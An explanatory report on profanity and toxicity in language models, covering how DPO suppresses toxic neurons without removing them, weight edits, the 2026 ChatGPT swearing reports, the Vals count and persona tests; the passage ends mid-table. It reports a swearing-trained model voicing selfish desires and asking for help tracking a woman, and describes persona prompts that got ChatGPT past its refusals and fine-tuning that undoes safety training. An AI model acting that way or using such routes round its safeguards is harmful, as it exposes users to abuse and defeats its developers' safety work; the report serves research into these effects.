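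The program also scales each update by 1 minus the value of σ, so the factor for this pair would fall from 0.50 to 0.29 at its next update. Pairs that the model already gets right therefore have less and less influence. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

In the example, the odds of the polite ending against the insult rise sixfold, from 1:2 to 3:1. If β were 0.1, they would have to rise by a factor of 7,776 to give the same loss, so a small β lets the model drift much further. The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two endings. Cutting "still waiting" to 5% and "an idiot" to about 1.7% would therefore lower it just as much, even though the polite ending would become rarer and other text would take its place.

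The formula comes from the same goal as InstructGPT's training, a high reward with a penalty for drift. For a reward r, the model that best meets this goal gives an answer the probability π_ref(y | x) × e^(r/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Rearranging gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. There are too many possible answers to compute Z in practice, but Z is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model. The penalty for drift doesn't need a separate term because it is implicit in the use of the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

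### Finding toxicity inside GPT-2

The loss specifies which answers should become more likely, but not how the weights should change. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated how the weights change in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters.

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers. For each token, it keeps a list of 1,024 numbers, and every layer adds to these numbers. Each layer includes 4,096 neurons, each with a key vector k and a value vector v. If x is the current list, a neuron's activation is m = f(k · x), where f is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings most negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds m × v to the list, so k determines when the neuron is active and v determines which words it makes more likely.

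Lee and colleagues located toxicity in three steps:

1. They trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using only the numbers in GPT-2's last layer. They used 561,808 comments from a Jigsaw competition, and the probe was right 94% of the time on comments held back for checking. Its weights form a direction that points towards toxicity.
2. They compared this direction with the value vectors of all 98,304 neurons and selected the 128 that pointed most nearly the same way.
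3. They checked which words each selected vector made more likely.

Some of the vectors promoted swear words. Others promoted insults that a list of swear words would miss, such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" for one vector and "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward" for another. GPT-2 therefore seems to represent several kinds of toxicity, including profanity.

A direction that helps a classifier doesn't necessarily influence what the model writes. To test this, the researchers subtracted the probe's direction from the last layer while GPT-2 continued the 1,199 most provocative prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Average toxicity, as scored by Perspective, fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting a single neuron's value vector lowered it to 0.305. Both directions therefore affected toxicity, and subtracting them didn't badly damage the model, since perplexity on Wikipedia text rose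 from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

### What DPO did to the toxic directions

Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 with DPO. They used Wikipedia sentences as prompts and created 24,576 pairs of continuations. GPT-2 generated the preferred ones normally and the toxic ones under PPLM, the steering method. Training stopped improving the results after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity had fallen to 0.208, a little lower than with any of the subtractions, and perplexity was 23.3.

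The toxic value vectors had hardly changed, and neither had the rest of the model's weights. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 would mean no change of direction. However, the toxic neurons had become much less active.

Lee and colleagues explain this as the combined effect of many tiny changes in earlier layers, which shift the running list of numbers so that it no longer triggers the toxic neurons. Suppose the list had only two numbers, (0.3, 2), and a toxic neuron had the key (1, 0). Their product is 0.3, so the neuron is active. If earlier layers shift the list by (−0.5, 0), it becomes (−0.2, 2) and the neuron is almost inactive, although its key and value vectors are the same. The second number, which might carry the subject of the sentence, hasn't changed.

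The researchers were surprised that the value vectors in earlier layers had mostly moved in the opposite direction to this shift. They attribute the opposite movement to the function f, which gives most inactive neurons a small negative activation. Multiplying a vector's change by a negative activation reverses the change, so thousands of nearly inactive neurons each contributed a little to the shift.

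Before DPO, GPT-2's most likely next word after the prompt "Holy" was a swear word. DPO made "cow" the most likely next word, but the swear word still ranked fourth.

Lee and colleagues then made a few of the toxic neurons easier to trigger, without further training. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, while perplexity stayed at 23.3. They conclude that DPO had bypassed the model's capacity for toxic text without removing it. They suspect this is because the penalty for drift favours small changes spread over the whole model, but they didn't test this.

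The reversal is good evidence that GPT-2 retained the capacity to produce toxic text after DPO, but weaker evidence about how DPO reduced its toxicity. Reactivating the toxic neurons can restore the insults even if DPO had suppressed most of them in some other way.

### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works mainly by silencing toxic neurons. They set the activations of these neurons in the original model to their average values after DPO and left everything else unchanged. If the explanation is right, this change should reduce toxicity nearly as much as DPO itself.

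The table gives toxicity on the same 1,199 prompts, this time scored by Detoxify. The last column shows the share of DPO's improvement that came from changing the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity.

| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons changed | After DPO | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
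| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

Even in GPT-2, the model that Lee and colleagues studied, the toxic neurons account for less than a quarter of the drop in toxicity from DPO. According to Yang and colleagues, the rest comes from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity, and the others increased it. The total effect of DPO is the difference between the two.

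A neuron can reduce toxicity without being a toxic neuron, because its contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by how closely its value vector aligns with the toxic direction. If a neuron has an alignment of 0.5 and its activation falls from 0.4 to 0.3, its contribution drops from 0.20 to 0.15. If another neuron points away from toxicity, with an alignment of −0.5, and its activation rises from −0.2 to −0.1, its contribution drops by the same amount, from 0.10 to 0.05. Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that reduce toxicity into four groups by the signs of their alignment and original activation. Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only the group in which both are positive.

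When the researchers changed all four groups of neurons at once, toxicity fell to 0.139 in GPT-2 and 0.138 in Mistral, lower than with DPO. In Llama and Gemma, it fell nearly as far as with DPO. These results are less remarkable given that the four groups contain about half of all the neurons and exclude exactly those that DPO moved toward toxicity.

The grouping also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. In a preliminary test on GPT-2 with three directions, most neurons pointed towards one kind of toxicity and away from another, so they no longer fitted neatly into a group. The finding that the toxic neurons explain little is better supported than the account of what explains the rest.

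In both studies, DPO barely changes the weights and leaves the capacity for toxic text in place, but their explanations differ on where the suppression happens. If DPO worked by suppressing a few neurons, a developer could make the effect permanent by deleting them. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this wouldn't achieve much. They also suggest that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the model might bring the toxicity back, though this is an inference from how widely the changes are spread.

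### Removing a toxic subspace from the weights

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, found that silencing the 500 most toxic value vectors lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from 2025. The remaining vectors can still combine to produce toxic words, and some vectors that look harmless produce them when their activation is negative.

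Their method, GLOSS, removes a whole subspace, meaning a set of directions and everything that can be made by combining them. It has three steps:

1. The program runs 500 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences through the model and finds the main directions in which their internal numbers differ at each layer.
2. It finds the words that each direction promotes most and calculates the share of them on a list of bad words. If 4 out of 10 are on the list, the direction scores 0.4. Only directions with unusually high scores go on to the next step.
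3. It combines the selected directions into one subspace and removes that subspace from the weights that produce each layer's output.

The third step removes the toxic part of the weights with a projection, W_clean = (I − P)W, where W is the original weights, I leaves a vector unchanged, and P picks out the part in the toxic subspace. If the only toxic direction were (1, 0), the vector (2, 1) would become (0, 1). The edited neurons then can't add anything in the toxic subspace, whatever their activations are.

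The table compares GLOSS with DPO on provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify scored the toxicity.

| Model | Toxicity: original | DPO | GLOSS | Perplexity: original | DPO | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.253 | 10.60 | 11.28 | 11.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 9.92 | 10.14 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 10.71 | 11.16 |
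| Gemma 2-9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 15.16 | 17.37 |

GLOSS reduced toxicity more than DPO in all four models, though DPO might have done better with more data. It was trained on 2,000 pairs here, while Lee and colleagues used about 6,000 on a much smaller model. When Duan and colleagues removed a random subspace of the same size instead, toxicity hardly changed and the text got worse, so the choice of directions matters.

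GLOSS raised perplexity by 5% to 15%, leaving it higher than with DPO in every model. A separate consistency score fell from 0.486 to 0.378 in Qwen3-14B. Such side effects would be expected if the toxic directions overlap with those for other concepts, as Li and colleagues argued in their study of 4chan text. Having a model examine its own output did slightly better than GLOSS on Qwen3-8B, with a toxicity of 0.243 and almost no change in perplexity, but it requires an extra check on every answer.

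The list of bad words is a more serious limitation. It favours directions that promote swearing, and Detoxify, which scores the result, also penalises profanity, so some of the measured improvement may come from less swearing rather than less abuse. Duan and colleagues say that another signal, such as a classifier's scores, could replace the list. The edit also applies to every request, whereas behaviour learned in training can depend on context. The edit could therefore make it harder for a model to swear when a user legitimately asks for a foul-mouthed pirate.

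### Further training can undo the habit

Someone who has a model's files can continue its training on different examples. Lee and colleagues cite 2023 studies in which such training undid a model's safety training, sometimes with as few as 100 examples. They also note that ordinary further training, known as fine-tuning, usually has no penalty for moving the weights away from those of the polite model. If the model still has the capacity for toxic text, the new examples don't have to teach it from scratch. A subspace edit isn't necessarily permanent either, because later training can change the edited weights.

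Fine-tuning can also change behavior that its examples don't seem to cover. In early 2025, researchers found that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later that year, an independent researcher tested whether training a model to swear would have a similar effect.

The researcher had Llama 3.1 8B, already trained to be a polite assistant, write about random Wikipedia topics. Another model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing but was told to keep them accurate and helpful. Two models checked the results and rejected any that insulted the reader, disparaged a group or added speculation, which left about 2,000 profane answers. The researcher trained one copy of Llama on these and another on the original, polite answers, then asked both copies the open-ended questions from the insecure-code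 research.

The profane copy swore, as expected, but it also became gruffer and less coherent. It scolded bored users while offering to help them. Some answers expressed selfish desires unusual for a commercial chatbot, such as wanting a body. When the model described how it would rule the world, it often proposed far-left policies such as extreme redistribution of wealth, though it presented them as good for people. In one answer, it asked for help tracking down a woman, whom it described in degrading terms.

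Malicious answers were fairly rare. The researcher read the 75 answers that an automatic judge had rated worst, and considered 10 of them malicious and another 2 selfish. The copy trained on polite answers gave no malicious ones. In the insecure-code research, the training examples were harmful to the user, and the model then behaved maliciously elsewhere. In this experiment, the examples were helpful apart from their language, and most of the new behaviour was consistent with imitating a person who swears a lot.

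The automatic judge at first gave very low ratings to answers that were profane but harmless, including 10 out of 100 for an enthusiastic description of a seed vault. The researcher changed the judge's instructions to say that profanity was acceptable, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. An automatic safety test could therefore rate a model as dangerous just because it swears.

This was an informal study of one small model. The same person designed the experiment and judged the answers, and relatives checked only 10 of the judgments. Nobody systematically read the answers that the automatic judge had rated more highly, so the count of 10 malicious answers doesn't give an overall rate. The study also reports no matching count for insecure code, so it can't show how much milder the effect of profanity is.

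It also doesn't establish why the model changed. Training may have given the model a coarser persona, but the swear words might also have influenced the rest of each answer, since a model tends to continue text in the style it began. The researcher suggested having the original model continue the profane answers from the first swear word. If it became just as gruff, the words already in the answer would explain much of the change.

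## ChatGPT's default against swearing and the swearing reported in 2026

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ChatGPT should avoid swearing by default. This rule has the lowest of five ranks, so a user can override it without mentioning swearing. In August 2026, users reported that ChatGPT had begun to swear without being asked. Three months later, the testing company Vals reported swear words in the output of 14 recent models, mostly in text that users don't normally see.

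### A rule that context can override

OpenAI ranks instructions so that a model can settle conflicts between them. The examples in the table are invented, except for the guideline.

| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody | No help with biological weapons, even in a comic song full of swearing |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI | No swearing in a version for schools |
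| Developer | The deployer | OpenAI | No swearing at the bank's customers |
| User | The user | OpenAI and the deployer | "Keep the swear words when you translate this" |
| Guideline | OpenAI | The deployer or the user, even by implication | Avoid swearing |

OpenAI uses "system message" only for its own instructions. The deployer's system prompt counts as a developer message, which ranks below OpenAI's fixed rules but above the user's requests.

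Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. A guideline can also be overridden by "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history", which is why the realistic pirate may swear even though the user hasn't mentioned swearing. OpenAI's other example, a rap about cats with plenty of profanity, would be acceptable at either level because the user explicitly asks for the profanity.

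To answer the pirate request, the model should first collect every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like a mistake. In a general chat, the pirate may curse because the request outranks the guideline. In the bank's assistant, the ban on swearing outranks the request, so any pirate should avoid swearing. If the user who asked for the rap then asks for a version to play to a grandmother, the model should follow the later request.

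Quoted text and ChatGPT's own earlier messages have no authority as instructions. A user who pastes in an abusive email for correction hasn't told ChatGPT to be abusive, and a swear word in one reply doesn't authorise another in the next. An earlier swear word may still make another more likely.

OpenAI puts as many rules as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. It still sets defaults because a model that chose its style afresh for each request would be less predictable. The disadvantage is that outsiders often can't tell whether ChatGPT has broken a guideline, because there is no threshold, as there is with a classifier, for how informal a conversation must be before swearing is appropriate.

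In 2025, chatbots seem to have sworn less readily than this rule allows. Before training Llama to swear, the independent researcher found that ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.1 wouldn't swear when imitating a sailor or a drill sergeant unless directly asked to swear. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### Claude and the rules for teenagers

Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets users ask for crude language within the deployer's limits, so both companies' rules allow the cat rap. Whether the pirate may swear is less clear under Anthropic's rules, because the constitution has no separate rank for defaults that context alone can override. But Anthropic expects Claude to judge what a person wants, so the pirate might well swear there too.

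Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns that its model may not always behave as intended, and promises to describe the discrepancies in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) mentions a bug report from December 2025 in which Claude responded to a broken coding challenge by swearing and saying it had done everything it could. This was a failure of the default unless someone had overridden it by asking for that style.

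OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec in December 2025. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with teenagers, as well as self-harm, dangerous activities, substance misuse and efforts to conceal harm. The summary doesn't mention swearing, and neither do the notes on the next update for teenagers, in August 2026, which clarified how ChatGPT should relate to them. On this evidence, a pirate character in a 15-year-old's roleplay could probably still swear, but ChatGPT should refuse to act out a bloody attack on a ship.

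OpenAI could make a stricter rule at the system level, where the Model Spec lets rules vary with the user's age, and neither teenagers nor deployers could override it. A company that wants a clean-spoken assistant for teenagers can already ban swearing in its own system prompt. That ban outranks both the guideline and the teenager's requests.

### What changed in August 2026

On 6 August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which had handled everyday chats in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced a new default model for the Free and Go plans and an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. MacRumors (2026) identified the new default as GPT-5.6 Luna and reported that it would reach users that week.

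According to Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a Business Insider report, ChatGPT's swearing increased early in the month, roughly when Luna became the default. Complaints began at about the same time. ChatGPT used an expletive to describe a quantity of sliced green onions in a recipe, and another in a conversation about a GitHub outage. OpenAI declined to comment.

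The explanation that spread in the press came from TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*. Its writer had been discussing an animated series with ChatGPT, saying things like "God damn" and criticising some of the characters. ChatGPT was the first to use the F-word, to describe one character's behaviour. Several of the writer's colleagues had noticed similar language. The writer pointed out that OpenAI had updated the Model Spec that week, and that it allows context to override the guideline against swearing. But he said he didn't know whether OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT more willing to swear.

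The Model Spec update probably didn't cause the swearing, because OpenAI published it on 18 August and users had noticed the swearing since early in the month. The rule wasn't new either, because the version dated 12 February (OpenAI, 2025) already contained the pirate example in the same words. OpenAI's list of changes for 18 August covers teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance for older models, and a new section on being clear about what a model can do. It ends with "a few other small changes", which could include an edit about swearing. But OpenAI would also have to retrain the model or alter its standing instructions, because editing the document doesn't change a model already in use.

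TechRadar also cited OpenAI's descriptions of updates that made ChatGPT "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone. OpenAI used those words in January 2026 about GPT-5.2 Instant, two versions before the one it replaced in August. In February, OpenAI said another update to the same model made responses "more measured and grounded in tone". The 2026 updates therefore don't show a steady move towards swearing.

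The change of models is a better explanation, though still conjecture, because it came at the right time and affected both free and paying users. According to MacRumors, the update was also meant to give ChatGPT's quick and slower modes a more consistent tone, so OpenAI had evidently worked on style. Swearing might have been a side effect of training the models to match the user's tone, or of new standing instructions. The new models may also have followed the Model Spec more closely than the 2025 chatbots that wouldn't swear when playing a sailor.

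Comparing the July and August versions of Sol and Luna would help find the cause of the swearing. OpenAI kept the July versions in its programming tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, and used the August versions for ordinary chats. Someone with access to both could send them the same conversations, with the same standing instructions, and count the swear words. If only the August versions swore, OpenAI's changes to the models that month would probably be the cause. If neither did, the instructions or the users' saved history would be more likely causes.

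Many users thought that ChatGPT was copying them. Alexis Boger, who uses it for work and recipes, told Business Insider that it had begun to mirror her own swearing, for example by recommending "big ass kolaches", a kind of pastry. She thought the swearing tapered off later. The Model Spec would allow such mirroring, because a user's history can override a guideline. But Вильтовский, in *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, quotes a Reddit user who rejected this explanation, saying they had never sworn at ChatGPT. If the user remembered correctly, mirroring can't explain every case. *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) had reported in April that ChatGPT produced swear words and insults in heated arguments, but hostility can't explain the swearing in recipes.

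Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from screenshots how much more often ChatGPT swore. Suppose people had 100 million conversations with it every day and one in a million contained an unprompted swear word. Users would then have 100 examples to post each day without any change in the model. Once the subject became popular, more people would look for examples and share them. Still, a real increase is likely, because so many people first noticed the swearing in the same month that OpenAI changed the model.

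According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often over several generations of models. OpenAI traced the habit to a feature that lets users choose a personality for ChatGPT. Adjusting a model's personality can therefore change its vocabulary in ways nobody intended. The same may have happened with swearing, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this in its release notes.

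Users who dislike the swearing can tell ChatGPT not to swear. Under the Model Spec, that is an explicit user-level instruction, so it outranks the guideline and still applies when the conversation is informal. The instruction may be lost in a very long conversation, because OpenAI cuts older messages when there is too much text for the model to process, and the user may not know. The models also change quickly. In November, OpenAI began offering paying users GPT-6.2 Sol for ordinary chats, and the reports from August don't show how often that model swears.

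### The Vals count

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users often see only a summary of it or none at all. In November 2026, Vals published a count of the swear words in the reasoning and answers of 102 models. The count covered more than 200,000 attempts at tasks from 21 tests, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*ИИ начал использовать нецензурную лексику при выполнении сложных задач*, 2026).

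Eighty-eight of the models never used any of the words that Vals was looking for. The other 14 did so in 635 cases, according to 24.kg's *Искусственный интеллект начал ругаться матом при решении сложных задач*, a report by a Kyrgyz news site. If each case is one attempt, that is at most about one attempt in 315. But three models swore far more often than that:

| Model | Share of attempts with swearing |
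|---|---|
| Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro | 8.2% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 4.8% |
| Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash | 4.5% |

Most of the swearing was in the reasoning. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, summed up the results as "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves". Inkling 2 Small was the exception, as it also sometimes swore in its answers.

All 14 models came out after 15 July 2026. Any that came out in the middle of that month must have had most of their training earlier, although TechSpot describes all 14 as trained after July. Claude had already sworn in an outburst in December 2025, before any of these models came out. Some models now swear often enough for a test like this to measure it, which seems to be new.

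Vals searched only for the F-word, its variants and a few milder outbursts, so a model could insult the user, swear in Chinese or use many other English swear words without being counted. The true rates of profanity may therefore be higher than the reported ones. The count also doesn't measure toxicity, since a model that curses a faulty program in its notes isn't attacking anybody.

A clean record also depends on how many attempts Vals examined. It examined about 2,000 per model on average, though it may not have divided them evenly. A model that swears in one of every 2,000 attempts on average would have a 37% chance of not swearing in 2,000 attempts ((1 − 1/2,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.37). Several of the 88 models could therefore swear occasionally.

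Testers may not be able to search the full text of some models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI shows developers at most a summary, which would probably leave out any swearing. A score of zero is therefore less informative for these models than for those whose developers release the full text.

### Swearing and failure

Attempts that contained swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all attempts. 24.kg reports what seems to be the same result, an 88% failure rate for attempts containing the F-word in one sample. The difficulty of the tasks could produce these figures by itself, so they don't establish that swearing makes a model fail or that it shows an attempt is about to fail.

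In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a model tries 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, and swears much more often during the hard ones.

| Tasks | Attempts | Successes | Attempts with swearing | Successes with swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Hard | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 150 | 12 (8%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 780 (39%) | 160 | 19 (12%) |

The totals match the Vals figures. The model swears in 8% of its attempts, about as often as MiMo V2.6 Pro. Its success rate is the same with or without swearing, at 70% on easy tasks and 8% on hard ones.

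Length could have a similar effect. Suppose each paragraph of reasoning has a 0.05% chance of containing a swear word, however well the work is going. An attempt with 20 paragraphs would have a 1% chance of containing one, and an attempt with 300 paragraphs would have a 14% chance. Models tend to write more when they can't find a solution, so failed attempts would contain more swearing even if failure itself didn't make the model swear.

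The swearing also came from only 14 models. If those models were weaker than the rest, their attempts would succeed less often whether or not they swore. Subject matter seems to affect how often models swear, since ПРАЙМ reports almost no swearing in tasks on law, tax and finance. That may be because people rarely swear in legal and financial documents, so a model that has just read a contract is less likely to swear.

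TechSpot concludes that swearing doesn't help models, whereas studies of people have found that it can help them get through hard problems. The Vals figures can't settle whether it helps models either. Suppose a model that gets stuck on a problem eventually solves it 5% of the time without swearing and 12% of the time with it. Swearing would more than double its chances, but attempts with swearing would still have a lower success rate than the overall 39%, which includes attempts where the model never got stuck.

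A better test would run one model on the same task many times and compare attempts of similar length. Researchers could also stop the model just after a swear word, replace the word with something mild such as "that didn't work", and let the model continue from each version. If the two versions succeeded equally often, the word itself would have no effect on the result.

### Why polite answers don't guarantee polite reasoning

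Preference training compares finished answers, so it may not affect the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. When developers train a model on mathematics or programming, they can base the reward solely on whether the result is correct. An attempt that reaches the right answer after a string of curses then earns the same reward as one that reaches it after calm notes, so the training doesn't favour the calm one.

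The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so some of the answer's politeness will probably carry over to the reasoning. This may partly explain why 88 models had clean records. But a model can also learn to write the two differently, because people judge the answer and may never look at the reasoning. TechSpot compares this to the way people separate what they say from what they think, though a model would produce the same pattern just by learning from polite answers and unedited notes.

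Not all developers expect a model's reasoning to meet the standard for its answers. OpenAI says it hides the reasoning partly for competitive reasons and partly because it may contain "unaligned content", such as thoughts about possible answers that would break the Model Spec. Swearing in the reasoning is a mild example of such content.

Frank says he doesn't fully understand why the newer models swear. His working theory is that companies now train models on longer and harder tasks, where the models reach more dead ends. Human writing about dead ends contains a lot of swearing, and a model that learned from it may swear when it reaches one. This would explain why the swearing is concentrated in difficult work, but not why most recent models avoid it.

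Training that rewards success makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely. If attempts with swearing failed more often than other attempts at the same task, this training should gradually reduce the swearing. But if swearing merely accompanied hard tasks, as in the invented table, the training would not reduce it, and the habit could survive. Frank's theory is therefore easier to accept if swearing has little to do with whether a particular attempt succeeds.

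A developer could remove the habit by penalising swear words in the reasoning as well. The logs would be more pleasant to read, but the model wouldn't get better at hard tasks, and researchers would lose a clue to where it got stuck. A company that only wants to protect its users can check the answers instead, which would also catch swearing like Inkling 2 Small's, which passed from its reasoning into its answers.

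## Personas, direct requests and hostile exchanges that override the default

In August 2026, some users thought ChatGPT was swearing because it was copying them. A conversation can change a model's tone without changing its weights or filters, and three studies have tested how much. One gave ChatGPT characters to play, another asked models directly to use swear words, and the third had ChatGPT supply lines for people in a quarrel.

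### Why a model takes on the tone of a conversation

A model continues whatever text comes before it, so a rude role or a quarrel makes a rude reply more likely. Preference training counteracts this effect.

In the ideal result of direct preference optimisation, the odds of a polite reply against a rude one are the odds before training multiplied by e^(d/β). Here d is the polite reply's reward minus the rude reply's, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In the invented example below, training multiplies the odds of a polite reply by 20 in every conversation.

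| Conversation | Polite against rude, before training | After training | Chance of a rude reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 9 to 1 | 180 to 1 | 0.6% |
| The model plays a rude character | 1 to 9 | 20 to 9 | 31% |
| Long exchange of insults | 1 to 99 | 20 to 99 | 83% |

The training is equally strong in all three conversations, but the text before the reply differs. Real training is less uniform, because people may prefer a rude answer when the user has asked for one, and models such as InstructGPT learned to follow such requests. A persona can therefore both make rude text a more natural continuation and serve as an instruction to be rude.

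### Ninety personas for ChatGPT

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to make the March 2023 version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) imitate 90 personas. These were 69 public figures such as politicians, dictators, journalists and athletes, 12 common names from six countries, and 9 simple descriptions such as "a good person" and "a bad person".

The researchers had each persona talk about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions, races, genders and professions. In most of the analysis, they asked for something negative about the subject. They collected 324,450 answers of this kind, and another 180,000 texts in which the personas continued sentences from RealToxicityPrompts.

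They reported two measures. The probability of responding is the share of requests for toxic text that the model answered instead of refusing. Toxicity is the highest Perspective score among five answers about the same subject, averaged over subjects. For the continuations, they generated only one text per prompt.

| Persona | Toxicity of answers | Probability of responding | Toxicity of continuations |
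|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 92% | 0.53 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| Journalists (average) | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |

Playing "a bad person" raised the toxicity of ChatGPT's answers almost sixfold. Some of that increase may come from the scoring, because more answers mean more chances of a high score. If the probability of responding applied to each of the five attempts, ChatGPT would give an average of 0.65 real answers per subject without a persona and 4.8 as "a bad person". But toxicity also rose from 0.09 to 0.42 in the continuations, where each prompt had only one attempt, so the persona made the text itself more toxic.

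Imitating real people had a smaller effect, which depended on the person's reputation. Deshpande and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad", and its answers correlated at 0.7 with the toxicity of ChatGPT's imitations. Nelson Mandela scored 0.13 and Richard Nixon 0.35. The imitations could be toxic without profanity. As Muhammad Ali, ChatGPT called the members of one profession "click-happy fools". The researchers note that these invented remarks may also defame the people ChatGPT imitates.

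Averaged over all personas, ChatGPT's answers were most toxic about sexual orientations (0.33) and genders (0.31), compared with 0.28 for religions and 0.22 for races. ChatGPT was more toxic about bisexual and asexual people than about heterosexual people, and more toxic about men and non-binary people than about women. Among races, scores ranged from 0.10 for Africans to 0.29 for Northern Europeans. When ChatGPT imitated dictators, it was especially harsh about former colonial powers, and harsher about countries in Europe and the Americas than about those in Africa and Asia.

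Perspective's bias against identity terms may have inflated the scores for sexual orientation. It is less likely to explain the scores for race, because that bias mainly affects groups that people often attack online. Deshpande and colleagues suspect bias in the human feedback that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. If raters mostly penalised insults to certain groups, the model might have learned to avoid only those insults.

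The persona was an override, because OpenAI provides the system prompt so that deployers can change how the model behaves. But many of the answers it produced were demeaning claims about religions and nationalities that the model was trained to refuse, and getting those was evasion. ChatGPT refused 87% of requests for toxic text when it had no persona, and only 4% when it played "a bad person". General jailbreaks are messages written to defeat a model's safety training on any subject, so they are a broader problem than offensive language.

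When the researchers simply asked the personas to say something about a subject, more than 8% of the answers still scored above 0.5 for toxicity. A deployer could expect some abuse from a chatbot set up as a dictator, but choosing a famous athlete as the persona is not obviously a request for abuse.

### Later tests of personas

These figures describe a model from 2023. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) examines dictator personas in Qwen, DeepSeek, Ernie and Hunyuan. For each request, the researchers divided the toxicity of the persona's answer by the toxicity of the model's default answer about the same group. Dictator personas raised this ratio markedly in Qwen and DeepSeek. In Hunyuan, the ratio stayed close to 1 for all personas, so they hardly affected the toxicity of its answers.

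Ernie had high ratios for every category of persona, but its default answers had almost no toxicity, so the ratios can show that a persona has an effect without showing that the answers are offensive. If toxicity rises from 0.01 to 0.05, it has increased fivefold, but few people would call the answer toxic. A rise from 0.20 to 0.50 is only 2.5 times, yet it might take an answer past a filter's threshold.

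Personas don't always make a model swear. In an independent researcher's informal check in 2025, playing a sailor or drill sergeant wasn't enough to make chatbots swear, which suggests that their training against profanity could outweigh a role that would naturally involve it.

Deshpande and colleagues want companies to publish specification sheets for their models that include the results of toxicity stress tests, much as manufacturers state the maximum current for a transistor. These sheets would help deployers, since ChatGPT would have looked safe in 2023 if tested only on its default behavior. They would need to cover the persona the deployer plans to use, because a model's toxicity when playing Mandela is a poor guide to its toxicity when playing Nixon.

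### SweEval asks for swear words directly

In *SweEval*, Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user asks for particular swear words. They wrote 109 requests in English, each with a gap for a swear word. Of these, 75 were for formal texts such as work emails, reports and sales pitches, and 34 were for informal ones such as messages to relatives. In one, a customer wants to complain about a broken kitchen appliance and include a given expression of frustration.

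They filled the gap with 25 swear words from each of eight languages, making 2,725 requests per language. The rest of each request stayed in English. They gave the requests to 13 open-weight models from 2023 or 2024 and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as harmful if it completed the task and included the swear word.

The table shows the share of requests with which some of the models complied. The last row is the average for all 13.

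| Model | English | Spanish | French | German | Hindi | Marathi | Bengali | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
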